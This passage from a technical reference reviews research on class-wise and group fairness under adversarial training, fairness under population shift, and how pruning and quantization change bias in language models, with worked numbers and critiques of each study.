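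Benz and colleagues tried to narrow the accuracy gap between classes by raising the weight of classes with below-average accuracy and lowering the weight of the others after every pass through the training data. With adversarial training, this reduced the gap between the worst class's robust accuracy and the average from more than 30 percentage points to about 15. But the worst class gained only about 7 points, and more than half of the narrowing came from a drop in average robust accuracy, from 48.8% to 40.2%.

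### Newer methods for the worst class

Newer methods help the worst class with a much smaller loss of average robust accuracy. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, note that the class with the worst robust accuracy on training images may not be the worst on test images, and that adjusting class weights can widen this mismatch. They instead use the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes attacked images of one class for another. Each column adds up to the error for one class, so the largest column total is the worst class's error. That total can't exceed the matrix's spectral norm (the most by which the matrix can lengthen a vector) multiplied by a constant. In a million random ten-class matrices, the constant never needed to exceed 1.16. Penalizing the spectral norm during training therefore holds down the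 worst class's error.

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, keep class weights but calculate them from a formula for the worst possible mix of classes, which a later part of this section explains. Both studies used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Study | Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | TRADES | 52.5% | 23.2% |
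| | TRADES, then their penalty | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Jin and colleagues, larger network with a million generated images | Published model | 63.3% | 35.1% |
| | Published model, then their penalty | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Zhi and colleagues | Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| | Their class weights | 46.6% | 32.3% |

The penalty improved both measures for the TRADES model, so that model was not on the frontier. Benz and colleagues' method probably caused much of their 8.6-point loss in average robust accuracy, although the networks and attacks differ. Even in the best of these models, the worst class is still 23 points below the average.

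Small differences in worst-class accuracy mean little when each class has few test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a worst-class accuracy of 36.3% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. An earlier method reached 35.4% in the same comparison, a difference smaller than the standard error. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class, Jin and colleagues raised worst-class robust accuracy from 0% to 4%, or from no images to two. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports accuracy on the worst 10% of classes for such datasets, to avoid relying on so few images.

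Whether more robust models treat classes less equally also depends on the measure. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scores each class in 22 published models by how far the model's confidence in the right answer exceeds its confidence in the next most likely one. This margin gives a lower limit on the change to an input needed to flip a prediction. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. The paper concludes that more robust models tend to have greater disparity, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the average score. But its Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, mostly falls as the average rises.

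The CIFAR-10 model described as the fairest has the smallest range of class scores, from 0.047 to 0.158. Another model's scores run from 0.335 to 0.654, so its worst class has more than twice the score of the "fairest" model's best class. Few people would prefer the model with the smaller range. However, these scores are based on confidence and may exaggerate the difference, since the two models' average robust accuracies are closer, at 73.7% and 78.8%.

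### Parity between men and women under attack

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) studied groups of people instead of classes. The groups are men and women, and the models predict income on the Adult data without sex as an input. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, and ran every experiment with three random seeds, each with a new split of the data.

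The attacker could change six numeric entries, including age, weekly working hours and capital gains, by up to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the attack strength. Rivas and Frank compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a parity budget. The budget limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked training examples. The five budgets ranged from 0.005 to 0.025, which correspond to differences of about 7 and 16 percentage points. This difference is a smooth proxy for the demographic parity gap, so limiting it doesn't guarantee any particular gap.

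The table shows average results for the middle budget, 0.015. "Attacked" refers to the strongest attack.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, attacked | True positive rate, men minus women, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points |
| | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 |
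| | Adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| | Adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

For logistic regression, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy under attack from 64.1% to 71.9%. It also prevented most of the increase in the parity gap that the attack caused with ordinary training, but it hardly changed the gap on clean data, from 19.0 points to 18.5. Adding the budget then cut the gap under attack from 19.2 points to 9.2 and lowered balanced accuracy to 67.3%, still 3.2 points higher than with ordinary training.

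However, adversarial training lowered the logistic regression's true positive rate on clean data by 9.2 points for women but only 4.1 points for men. Women already had the lower rate, so this resembles the image results, where the classes that were harder to recognize lost the most. Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and Rivas, in which adversarial training on the same dataset increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds.

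### Why tighter parity reversed the true positive rates

As the budget became tighter, the parity gap shrank, but the difference in true positive rates passed through zero and grew in the other direction. These are the averages for logistic regression under the strongest attack:

| Budget | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | True positive rate, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 70.7% | 15.4 points | 9.8 points |
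| 0.020 | 69.2% | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.015 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| 0.010 | 65.3% | 6.3 | −8.1 |
| 0.005 | 59.0% | 0.3 | −19.9 |

With the tightest budget, balanced accuracy was 5 points lower than with ordinary training. The neural network was still about 4 points ahead of ordinary training at that budget. Its parity gap was 2.9 points, but its true positive rate was 22.5 points higher for women than for men.

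Rivas and Frank explain the reversal with an identity. Let b be the share of a group that earns more than $50,000, let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates, and let m and w stand for men and women. Then

parity gap = bₘ × (TPRₘ − TPR𝓌) + (1 − bₘ) × (FPRₘ − FPR𝓌) + (bₘ − b𝓌) × (TPR𝓌 − FPR𝓌).

The published rates imply that b is about 31% for men and 11% for women. For the adversarially trained logistic regression on clean data, the parity gap of 18.5 points consists of about 5.4 points from true positives, 5.4 from false positives and 7.6 from the difference in base rates. With the 0.015 budget, the gap is 9.1 points, and the same parts are −0.9, 1.6 and 8.4. The base-rate part didn't shrink, so the whole reduction came from the two error-rate parts.

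The error-rate parts would have to add up to about −8 points to close the remaining gap. False positives can't contribute much, because the false positive rate was already low in both groups. If it stayed at 2.5% for women, the false-positive part could fall no lower than −1.7 points, even with no false positives among men. The rest has to come from a lower true positive rate for men than for women.

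The parity gap narrowed mainly because men received fewer positive predictions. On clean data, the 0.015 budget reduced the share of men with a positive prediction from 24.9% to 16.5%, while the share for women rose only from 6.4% to 7.3%. The true positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women, which turned men's original 17.3-point lead into a 3-point lead for women. A developer who monitored only the parity gap would see steady progress and miss that the true positive rate gap had reversed, mostly because of men's losses.

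### What the experiment leaves open

The training attack took ten steps of 0.01 standard deviations, starting from the original entry, so it could move an entry by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a third of what the strongest test attack allowed. Stronger training attacks might have made the models more robust or changed the gaps between men and women. The test attack used only one random starting point, so a more thorough attack might lower the measured accuracies. The test attack could also change a person's years of education without changing the matching education category, which would make some attacked records inconsistent.

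Three seeds are too few to show at which budget the gap reverses. At the 0.015 budget, the logistic regression's true positive rate gap under attack averaged −2.7 points with a standard deviation of 5.1, and men still had the higher rate for one of the three seeds. The reversal is much clearer at the tightest budget, where the average gap of −19.9 points is more than three standard deviations below zero.

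Rivas and Frank acknowledge that they did not test fairness training without adversarial training. The experiment therefore can't show whether adversarial training increases or reduces the performance lost by enforcing parity, or whether a model trained only for parity would be easier to attack.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also account for some of the measured loss in balanced accuracy. For logistic regression under the strongest attack, the 0.015 budget lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points but AUC only from 0.857 to 0.854, so the model still ranked people almost as well. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the balanced accuracy, though it would also have changed the parity gap. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest another comparison, using separate thresholds for men and women on the adversarially trained model.

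### How fairness training can make attacks easier

Fairness training can reduce robustness by moving the decision boundary closer to many of the cases. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, analyze the same kind of problem as Xu and colleagues, with one compact and one spread-out class. Their fairness criterion is equal error rates. In the example above, a cutoff of 1.33 achieves this:

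| Cutoff | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, 1.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Most accurate, 1.66 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Most robust, 1.92 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

Fairness requires moving the most accurate cutoff toward the compact class, while robustness requires moving it away. Tran and colleagues prove that the most accurate cutoff always lies between the fair and robust ones, as long as the attack is not too strong and the classes don't differ too much in spread. They also prove that the fair cutoff has the smallest average distance to the cases. This is because when two equally common classes have equal error rates, half of all cases lie on each side of the cutoff, which makes it the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data.

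However, average distance is only a rough guide to robustness. In the example, it is 2.13 for the fair cutoff and 2.14 for the most accurate one, but their errors under attack differ by 2 points. Robustness depends on how many correctly classified cases lie within the attacker's reach. Classes with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example with three such classes, one of which lies much closer to a decision boundary than the others.

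The proof uses a single feature and treats the two output classes as the groups, so it doesn't directly cover parity between men and women. Tran and colleagues report the same pattern in neural networks for several image tasks. In one example, networks predict age groups from photos of faces, and the same amount of noise changes the fair network's predictions but not the ordinary network's.

Rivas and Frank's results show no such effect overall. Adding the 0.015 budget to adversarial training slightly lowered the attack success rate for logistic regression, from 2.4% to 1.9%. But the rate rose from 0.7% to 1.1% for women, while it fell from 3.3% to 2.4% for men. The numbers are small, but they fit a pattern Cresswell describes, in which a fairness method gives an underrepresented group more influence on the model and makes that group more vulnerable to attack.

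### Training for the worst group

Fairness and robustness can also be the same objective, since worst-group accuracy measures both. If the groups change in size but the distribution of people within each group stays the same, overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy. Training that raises worst-group accuracy therefore helps the group the model serves worst and raises the minimum overall accuracy under such a change.

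In the loan table at the start of this reference, accuracy is 85.5% for group A and 77% for group B. Overall accuracy is 83.8% when group B makes up 20% of applicants, but it would fall to 78.7% if group B made up 80%. Suppose training for the worst group gave a model with 80% accuracy in both groups. This model would be less accurate overall than the first model on the original applicants, but more accurate if group B made up more than about 65% of applicants.

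As Shah and colleagues note, Sagawa and colleagues proposed such a method, group DRO, in 2020 after showing that ordinary training can fail minority groups. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set. The method of Zhi and colleagues applies the same idea to output classes under attack. It considers every mix of classes within a distance η of an equal mix, where distance means the chi-squared divergence. The highest average loss over these mixes is

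average loss + √(η × variance of the class losses),

as long as the formula gives no class a negative weight. The calculation is the same for groups of people. Suppose two equally large groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.4 and their variance is 0.04. With η = 0, the objective is the ordinary average, 0.4. With η = 0.25, it is 0.4 + √0.01 = 0.5, which corresponds to a weight of 75% on the worse group. With η = 1, all the weight is on the worse group and the objective is its loss, 0.6. A developer can therefore choose how large a change in the mix to prepare for. Zhi and colleagues usually set η below 1 for ten or more classes, because training often fails with larger values.

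The guarantee covers only changes in the sizes of the groups that the developer has listed. It gives no protection if the people within a group change, or if the model does worst on a smaller group that nobody has labeled. It also doesn't require the groups to have similar accuracy. A model with accuracies of 95% and 81% on two groups has higher worst-group accuracy than one with 80% on both, but a much larger gap between the groups.

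### Whether fairness survives a change in population

A model that meets a fairness limit on one population may break it on another, depending on what changes and how the limit defines fairness. The definitions imply the following for a model that stays the same:

| What changes | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Stays the same | Stays the same |
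| The share of positive outcomes within a group, while people with each outcome look the same as before | Can change | Stays the same |
| The mix of inputs within a group | Can change | Can change |
| The link between inputs and outcomes, with the same inputs | Stays the same | Can change |

For example, in the loan table, 60% of group B would repay, and the model approves 75% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. If only 40% would repay and those two approval rates stayed the same, the model would approve 42% of group B instead of 53%. The parity gap would grow from 29.5 points to 40.5, but the equal opportunity gap would remain at 15. Neither result would mean that the model had changed how it treats individual applicants.

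Attacks only partly test whether a model stays fair when its inputs change. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, the strongest attack widened the parity gap of the ordinary logistic regression from 19.0 points to 23.9. With adversarial training and the 0.015 budget, the gap was 9.1 points on clean data and 9.2 under attack. Parity was therefore stable under the kind of change the model had trained on, but this is weak evidence about other changes, such as a move to another region or a recession. Benz and colleagues found that the worst class differs between attacks and random damage, which is a reason not to generalize from one kind of change to another.

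A change of 2 or 3 points in the equal opportunity gap may also be noise, since in the previous section the gap varied by about that much across random splits of Adult. A lender can recheck its parity gap as soon as it has scored enough new applicants and knows their groups, but it must wait for repayment records to recheck the equal opportunity gap.

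## Experiments that change a model's size, precision or compute

Pruning and quantization reduce the memory or compute a model needs, but they change some of its answers. Overall accuracy often stays almost the same, so a developer may not notice if the new mistakes mainly affect one group of people, or if the model starts producing stereotypes that it did not produce before. Estimates of both the savings and the harm depend on how researchers measure them.

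### Cost measures that disagree

Dehghani and colleagues warned in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that different cost measures can rank the same models differently. Pruned language models are a clear example. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, removed up to 70% of the weights in the layers of three models, then measured file size and speed on Apple hardware. Here is the largest of the three after pruning, next to the smallest before pruning:

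| Model | Nonzero weights | Size on disk | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, 70% pruned | About 3.4 billion | 18.52 GB | 0.455 seconds |
| Phi-3.5-mini, unpruned | About 3.8 billion | 7.65 GB | 0.158 seconds |

The pruned Gemma has fewer nonzero weights, but it takes up more than twice the space and takes almost three times as long to run. Pruning didn't save space or time for any of the three models, because the pruned weights remained as zeros.

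Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, can save time if the zeros follow a pattern that the hardware supports. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) removed two of every four neighboring weights from Qwen-2.5-7B, a pattern that NVIDIA's A100 processor supports. The model's speed rose from 27.5 to 73.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and its estimated carbon emissions fell from 0.100 to 0.038 kilograms per million tokens. Both figures improved by a factor of about 2.65, so the researchers probably calculated the emissions from the running time. Halving the multiplications could at most double the speed, so something else in the setup probably contributed too.

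Quantization usually saves both space and time, but not equally. Storing weights with 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks them to about a quarter of their size. *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) reports that this reduced Mistral-7B's time per token from 10.3 milliseconds to 4.6, making the model a little over twice as fast.

### Early results on photographs of faces

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained neural networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They trained 30 at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from the randomness of training. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

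They reported the effect of 95% pruning on each group as a percentage of the group's original error rate. Converted into actual rates, the results are:

| Group | Error | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
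| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasized the false positive rate, which rose by 50% for men but only 6% for women. They linked this to the small number of blond men in the training data (0.85% of the images, compared with 14% for blond women). But the false negative rate rose more for women, as did the total error (1.8 points, compared with 0.6 for men). Which sex was affected more therefore depends on the measure. The age results are more consistent, since all three error rates rose more for older people.

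Hooker and colleagues also compared predictions image by image, looking for images that most of the compressed networks labeled differently from most of the uncompressed ones. They found 5,057 such images at 95% pruning and about 400 after 8-bit quantization, and rare attributes were overrepresented among them. This method finds changes that don't show up in an average, and it doesn't require group labels.

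Tran and colleagues, whose bound on the damage from pruning appears in the theory section, tested pruning on another set of face photographs. Accuracy for white people, who made up 42% of the images, held steady and even rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy for the smallest group, "Others", with 7% of the images, started lower and dropped sharply. The network's task was to classify ethnicity, so the groups were the labels it predicted. A pruned network that predicted "white" more often would produce the same pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pruning would hurt the same people in a task such as detecting a smile.

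### Comparing a language model's responses one by one

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, made this kind of paired comparison on a much larger scale. They quantized 10 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in five ways each, one using 8 bits and four using 4 bits. They then tested the 10 original models and the 50 quantized ones on almost 86,000 questions from 13 bias datasets.

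Nine of the datasets have fixed answer options. One is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. Hua and colleagues used only the BBQ questions where the description doesn't give the answer, so the right answer is always "unknown".

An option's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, so that long options are not at a disadvantage. For example, a two-token option with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every model therefore answers every question, so each answer before quantization can be paired with one afterward.

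The paired answers also allow a permutation test of whether quantization changed the overall bias score. For each question, a program randomly swaps or keeps the answers from before and after quantization. It then recalculates the change in the overall score, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. If the real change is larger than almost all of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

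After a correction for the large number of tests, only 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were significant, and bias fell about as often as it rose. But many responses changed even where the overall score didn't change significantly. The share that flipped between biased and unbiased was 13–14% on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If 100 of 1,000 responses go from biased to unbiased and another 100 go the other way, the score stays the same even though 20% of responses have flipped.

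The 21% figure is less reliable than the others. FMT10K has no fixed answer options, so Hua and colleagues used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether each response was harmful. They checked its judgments by hand on three other datasets and found that only 64% of the changes it had detected were real.

A change that isn't statistically significant may also be real. FMT10K has 1,655 questions, so 21% is about 350 flips. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the counts in the two directions would typically differ by about 19 responses, or 1.1 percentage points. The test could therefore easily miss a true shift of one or two points, and it would miss larger shifts for a single type of bias, such as age.

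Quantization flipped uncertain responses most often. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the option scores, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). Responses above 0.66 flipped 10–20% of the time, while those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% on most datasets. This would be expected if rounding changed the scores slightly, altering the response only when the top options were nearly tied. When Hua and colleagues used extra training to make models less certain before quantization, more responses flipped, although the training may have changed the models in other ways.

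Using more bits made overall scores more stable. They changed significantly in about 2% of cases with 8 bits and 9–13% with 4 bits, depending on the method. Using a larger model did not reliably help, and the 14-billion-parameter model was no more stable than much smaller ones.

Averages also hid differences between groups. Across all models, the share of biased BBQ responses fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for questions about men. In the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The paper also reports extremes of −14.1% and +18.6% "within the same model", but in its detailed results they come from two different models. Chance probably exaggerates these figures, because they are the largest changes among many combinations of group, model and method.

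The study doesn't compare quantization with other small changes, such as rewording a question. If rewording flipped as many responses, the results would mainly show that these models give unstable answers to such questions even without quantization.

### Why studies of compressed language models disagree

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models quantized to between 3 and 8 bits. At 8 bits, most results stayed close to those of the original models. With fewer bits, bias tended to rise when measured in the text a model wrote, but to fall or hardly change when measured by comparing the probabilities the model gave to different sentences.

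Quantizing LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3 bits with one method raised its bias score on BBQ from 3.8 points to 13.0. On RedditBias, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, the same compression moved the score from 73.4% to 66.7%, closer to the neutral value of 50%. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization had lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence, so they attribute the apparent improvement to greater uncertainty. A model with no knowledge of language would also score 50%. The compression also lowered LLaMA's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.1% to 42.6%.

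Some of Marcuzzi and colleagues' results look erratic. On a fairness test with only 200 prompts, LLaMA's demographic parity gap was 6.1 points before quantization, 0.2 with one 4-bit method and 13.8 with the 8-bit version of the same method. They also removed empty answers and refusals before scoring. If a compressed model refuses more often, its scores before and after compression are based on different sets of questions.

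Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found the clearest relationship between the number of bits and bias. They asked three models 12,148 BBQ questions five times each, with some randomness in the answers. For each model, they counted the questions that never produced a stereotyped answer before quantization but did at least once afterward. They also measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

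| Model | New stereotyped answers, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Random variation between runs can explain few of the changes at 3 bits, because the rates at 8 bits are all below 1%. The published averages imply that the affected questions produced a stereotyped answer about 90% of the time at 3 bits. Perplexity did not reliably indicate the damage. It rose least for Mistral, which had almost three times Qwen's rate of new stereotyped answers.

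However, the table counts changes in only one direction. Questions that had always produced a stereotyped answer did so less often after 3-bit quantization. Across all questions and models, the averages were:

| Answer | Original models | 3-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| The stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |

The share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, and the answers that replaced them were split almost equally between the stereotyped person and the other person. Stereotyped answers rose by 38%, but BBQ's standard bias score for these questions, which is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that name the other person, barely moved, from 11.4 points to 11.5. The increase in stereotyped answers still matters, because a model that accuses somebody without evidence does harm whichever person it names. But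 these averages don't support the claim that quantization made the models rely more on stereotypes in particular.

This also helps explain why Hua and colleagues, by contrast, found little change in overall BBQ scores. They used the standard score and didn't go below 4 bits, a level at which Rath and Maliakkal found much smaller effects. How they extracted answers also mattered. Before quantization, their models gave the "unknown" option on BBQ almost no probability, and the typical entropy was about 0.63, the value for an even choice between two of three options, so quantization could hardly reduce "unknown" answers. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a single letter instead, and their models chose "unknown" about three quarters of the time.

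The results also depend on the model. Qwen was the most stable model in Rath and Maliakkal's experiment. When Marcuzzi and colleagues quantized models to 3 bits, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's BBQ score did not change, while LLaMA's more than tripled.

The pruning study by Rath and Maliakkal raises the same question about measures. They used Wanda, a method that removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. At 70% pruning, 48–59% of the questions that had never produced a stereotyped answer did so at least once. The last column of this table is the standard bias score, calculated from their results:

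| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped person | Other person | Standard bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 92.9% → 33.7% | 6.5% → 33.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% | 5.9 → 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% → 26.5% | 28.2% → 40.5% | 11.3% → 33.0% | 16.9 → 7.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8% → 27.0% | 14.9% → 38.1% | 5.3% → 34.9% | 9.6 → 3.2 |

The pruned Gemma chose each of the three options about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. The standard score fell for all three models because they had largely lost the ability to identify unanswerable questions.

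At 50% pruning, Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers went from 28.2% to 51.9%. Rath and Maliakkal compare this share with a chance level of 33%, but a model that never answered "unknown" and picked a person at random would reach 50%. On questions about age, the share was 61.7%, which random choice can't explain. They conclude that pruning methods that preserve perplexity better are more dangerous, but this conclusion rests mainly on Mistral. The other two models gave about as many stereotyped answers at 50% pruning as before, although their perplexity rose much more.

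### Compression designed to limit bias

GPTQ, a common quantization method, rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output on sample texts changes as little as possible. Fair-GPTQ uses pairs of sample sentences, one with a stereotype and one with its opposite, and adds a penalty for treating them differently. It looks for quantized weights W′ that minimize

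‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖².

W is the layer's original weights, X₀ and X₁ are its inputs from the two sentences, and α is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a layer has two weights, 2 and 1, and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the outputs are 3 and 1. Ignoring rounding, an α of 0.5 leaves the first weight at 2, because its input is the same for both sentences, and reduces the second from 1 to 0.5. The outputs become 2.5 and 1.5, which halves the difference between them but moves each one 0.5 away from its original value.

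Proskurina and colleagues tested Fair-GPTQ with an α of 0.1. UnQover is a set of questions like BBQ's, for which the right answer is "unknown", and HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning.

| Model | Version | Perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy | UnQover accuracy | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Original | 5.75 | 62.7% | 35.6% | 10.3 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.88 | 62.3% | 33.3% | 4.6 |
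| | Fair-GPTQ, 4 bits | 6.29 | 60.6% | 58.9% | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 6.99 | 57.5% | 30.1% | 10.7 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 7.37 | 57.3% | 14.0% | 5.0 |
| | Fair-GPTQ, 4 bits | 7.38 | 57.0% | 26.7% | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | Original | 5.50 | 61.2% | 24.9% | 10.3 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.65 | 60.3% | 27.6% | 4.6 |
| | Fair-GPTQ, 4 bits | 6.28 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 4.6 |

Compared with GPTQ, Fair-GPTQ greatly improved Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on UnQover and lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag by less than 2 points. For LLaMA, it recovered most of what ordinary quantization had lost. On the base version of Mistral, which has no extra instruction training, Fair-GPTQ was slightly worse than GPTQ on all three quality measures in the table. It added no time per token for any model.

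These gains depend on the benchmark and the settings. Ordinary GPTQ halved LLaMA's accuracy on UnQover but raised it from 37.8% to 48.6% on BBQ, although both benchmarks require the same kind of answer. Raising α to 0.25 brought Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on UnQover to 75.5%, but raising it to 0.5 cut accuracy to 39.5%. A model could score 100% on UnQover by answering "unknown" to every question, so Proskurina and colleagues tested one model on BBQ questions that contain the answer. Its bias fell for nationality, gender and religion but rose for disability and race.

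They also combine HellaSwag accuracy, UnQover accuracy and speed into a single distance from a perfect result. They score speed by where each model's time falls between the fastest and slowest in the comparison. Adding an even slower model would therefore change the other models' scores, much as adding a model can change a hypervolume.

Debias-SparseGPT applies a similar idea to pruning, but it penalizes changes in the difference between paired sentences, so it is designed to preserve the original model's behavior. When it removed one in four of LLaMA's weights, UnQover accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary SparseGPT and 30.1% for the unpruned model. MMLU accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary SparseGPT and 63.2% for the unpruned model. The reason for the UnQover gain is unclear, because only preserving the original model's behavior would not double its score.

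The pruning pattern that made Qwen-2.5-7B 2.65 times faster did much more damage. Removing two of every four weights with Debias-SparseGPT lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.7% to 48.2% and UnQover accuracy from 73.2% to 24.9%, which was worse than with ordinary SparseGPT. When Proskurina and colleagues added 256 ordinary conversations to the sample texts, the figures rose to 54.2% and 47.3%. In the earlier study, 4-bit Fair-GPTQ made the same model about twice as fast, kept UnQover accuracy at 73.6% and lowered HellaSwag accuracy by only 1.6 points. Quantization looks like the better choice for this model unless the extra speed is essential.

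### Whether more compute makes a model harder to attack

None of these compression experiments measured robust accuracy. The share of responses that flip after quantization is a poor substitute, because a model could be very stable under quantization and still be easy to attack. Rounding errors have more or less random directions, while an attacker chooses the worst one. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 products of a weight and a feature, where every weight and feature has size 1. Changing each weight by 0.004 in a random direction typically moves the score by 0.004 × √10,000 = 0.4. Changing each feature by 0.004 in the worst direction moves it by 0.004 × 10,000 = 40.

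Developers can also use more computation to make a model more robust, either in training or when the model answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on four benchmarks with attacked images. The ordinary version had an average score of 1.0. FARE, whose image-processing part had received a small amount of adversarial training, scored 20.1, and Delta2, with adversarial training on a far larger scale, scored 61.5. The versions differ in more than the amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra training compute. The paper also cites 2024 work by Bartoldson, one of its co-authors, which suggested that scaling up existing forms of adversarial training is a highly inefficient way to gain robustness.

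The effect of extra computation when answering is easier to test because the model's weights stay the same. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text-based attacks but helped much less against altered images. McDonald and colleagues think this is because a model must already understand an attacked image fairly well before it can reason about it. They gave the three versions of LLaVA 200 images, with 30 possible answers for each, and let each version write either up to 5 tokens or up to 500 tokens of step-by-step reasoning.

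| Model | Clean images, short answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked images, short answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, only the gains for FARE and Delta2 were significant at McDonald and colleagues' chosen 1% level. But LLaVA gained 13 images and FARE gained 19, a small difference in a set of 200. The results for larger models support the explanation better. Reasoning helped an ordinary 90-billion-parameter model by 5 points on clean images but only half a point on attacked ones. For a 20-billion-parameter model designed to reason at length, thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved robustness only after its image-processing part was adversarially trained.

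The table also shows how differences in computation can hide a trade-off. With the same amount of reasoning, FARE was 71.0% accurate on clean images and the ordinary LLaVA was 82.0% accurate, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Without reasoning, the ordinary LLaVA was 69.5% accurate, so comparing that result with FARE's 71.0% would miss the loss.

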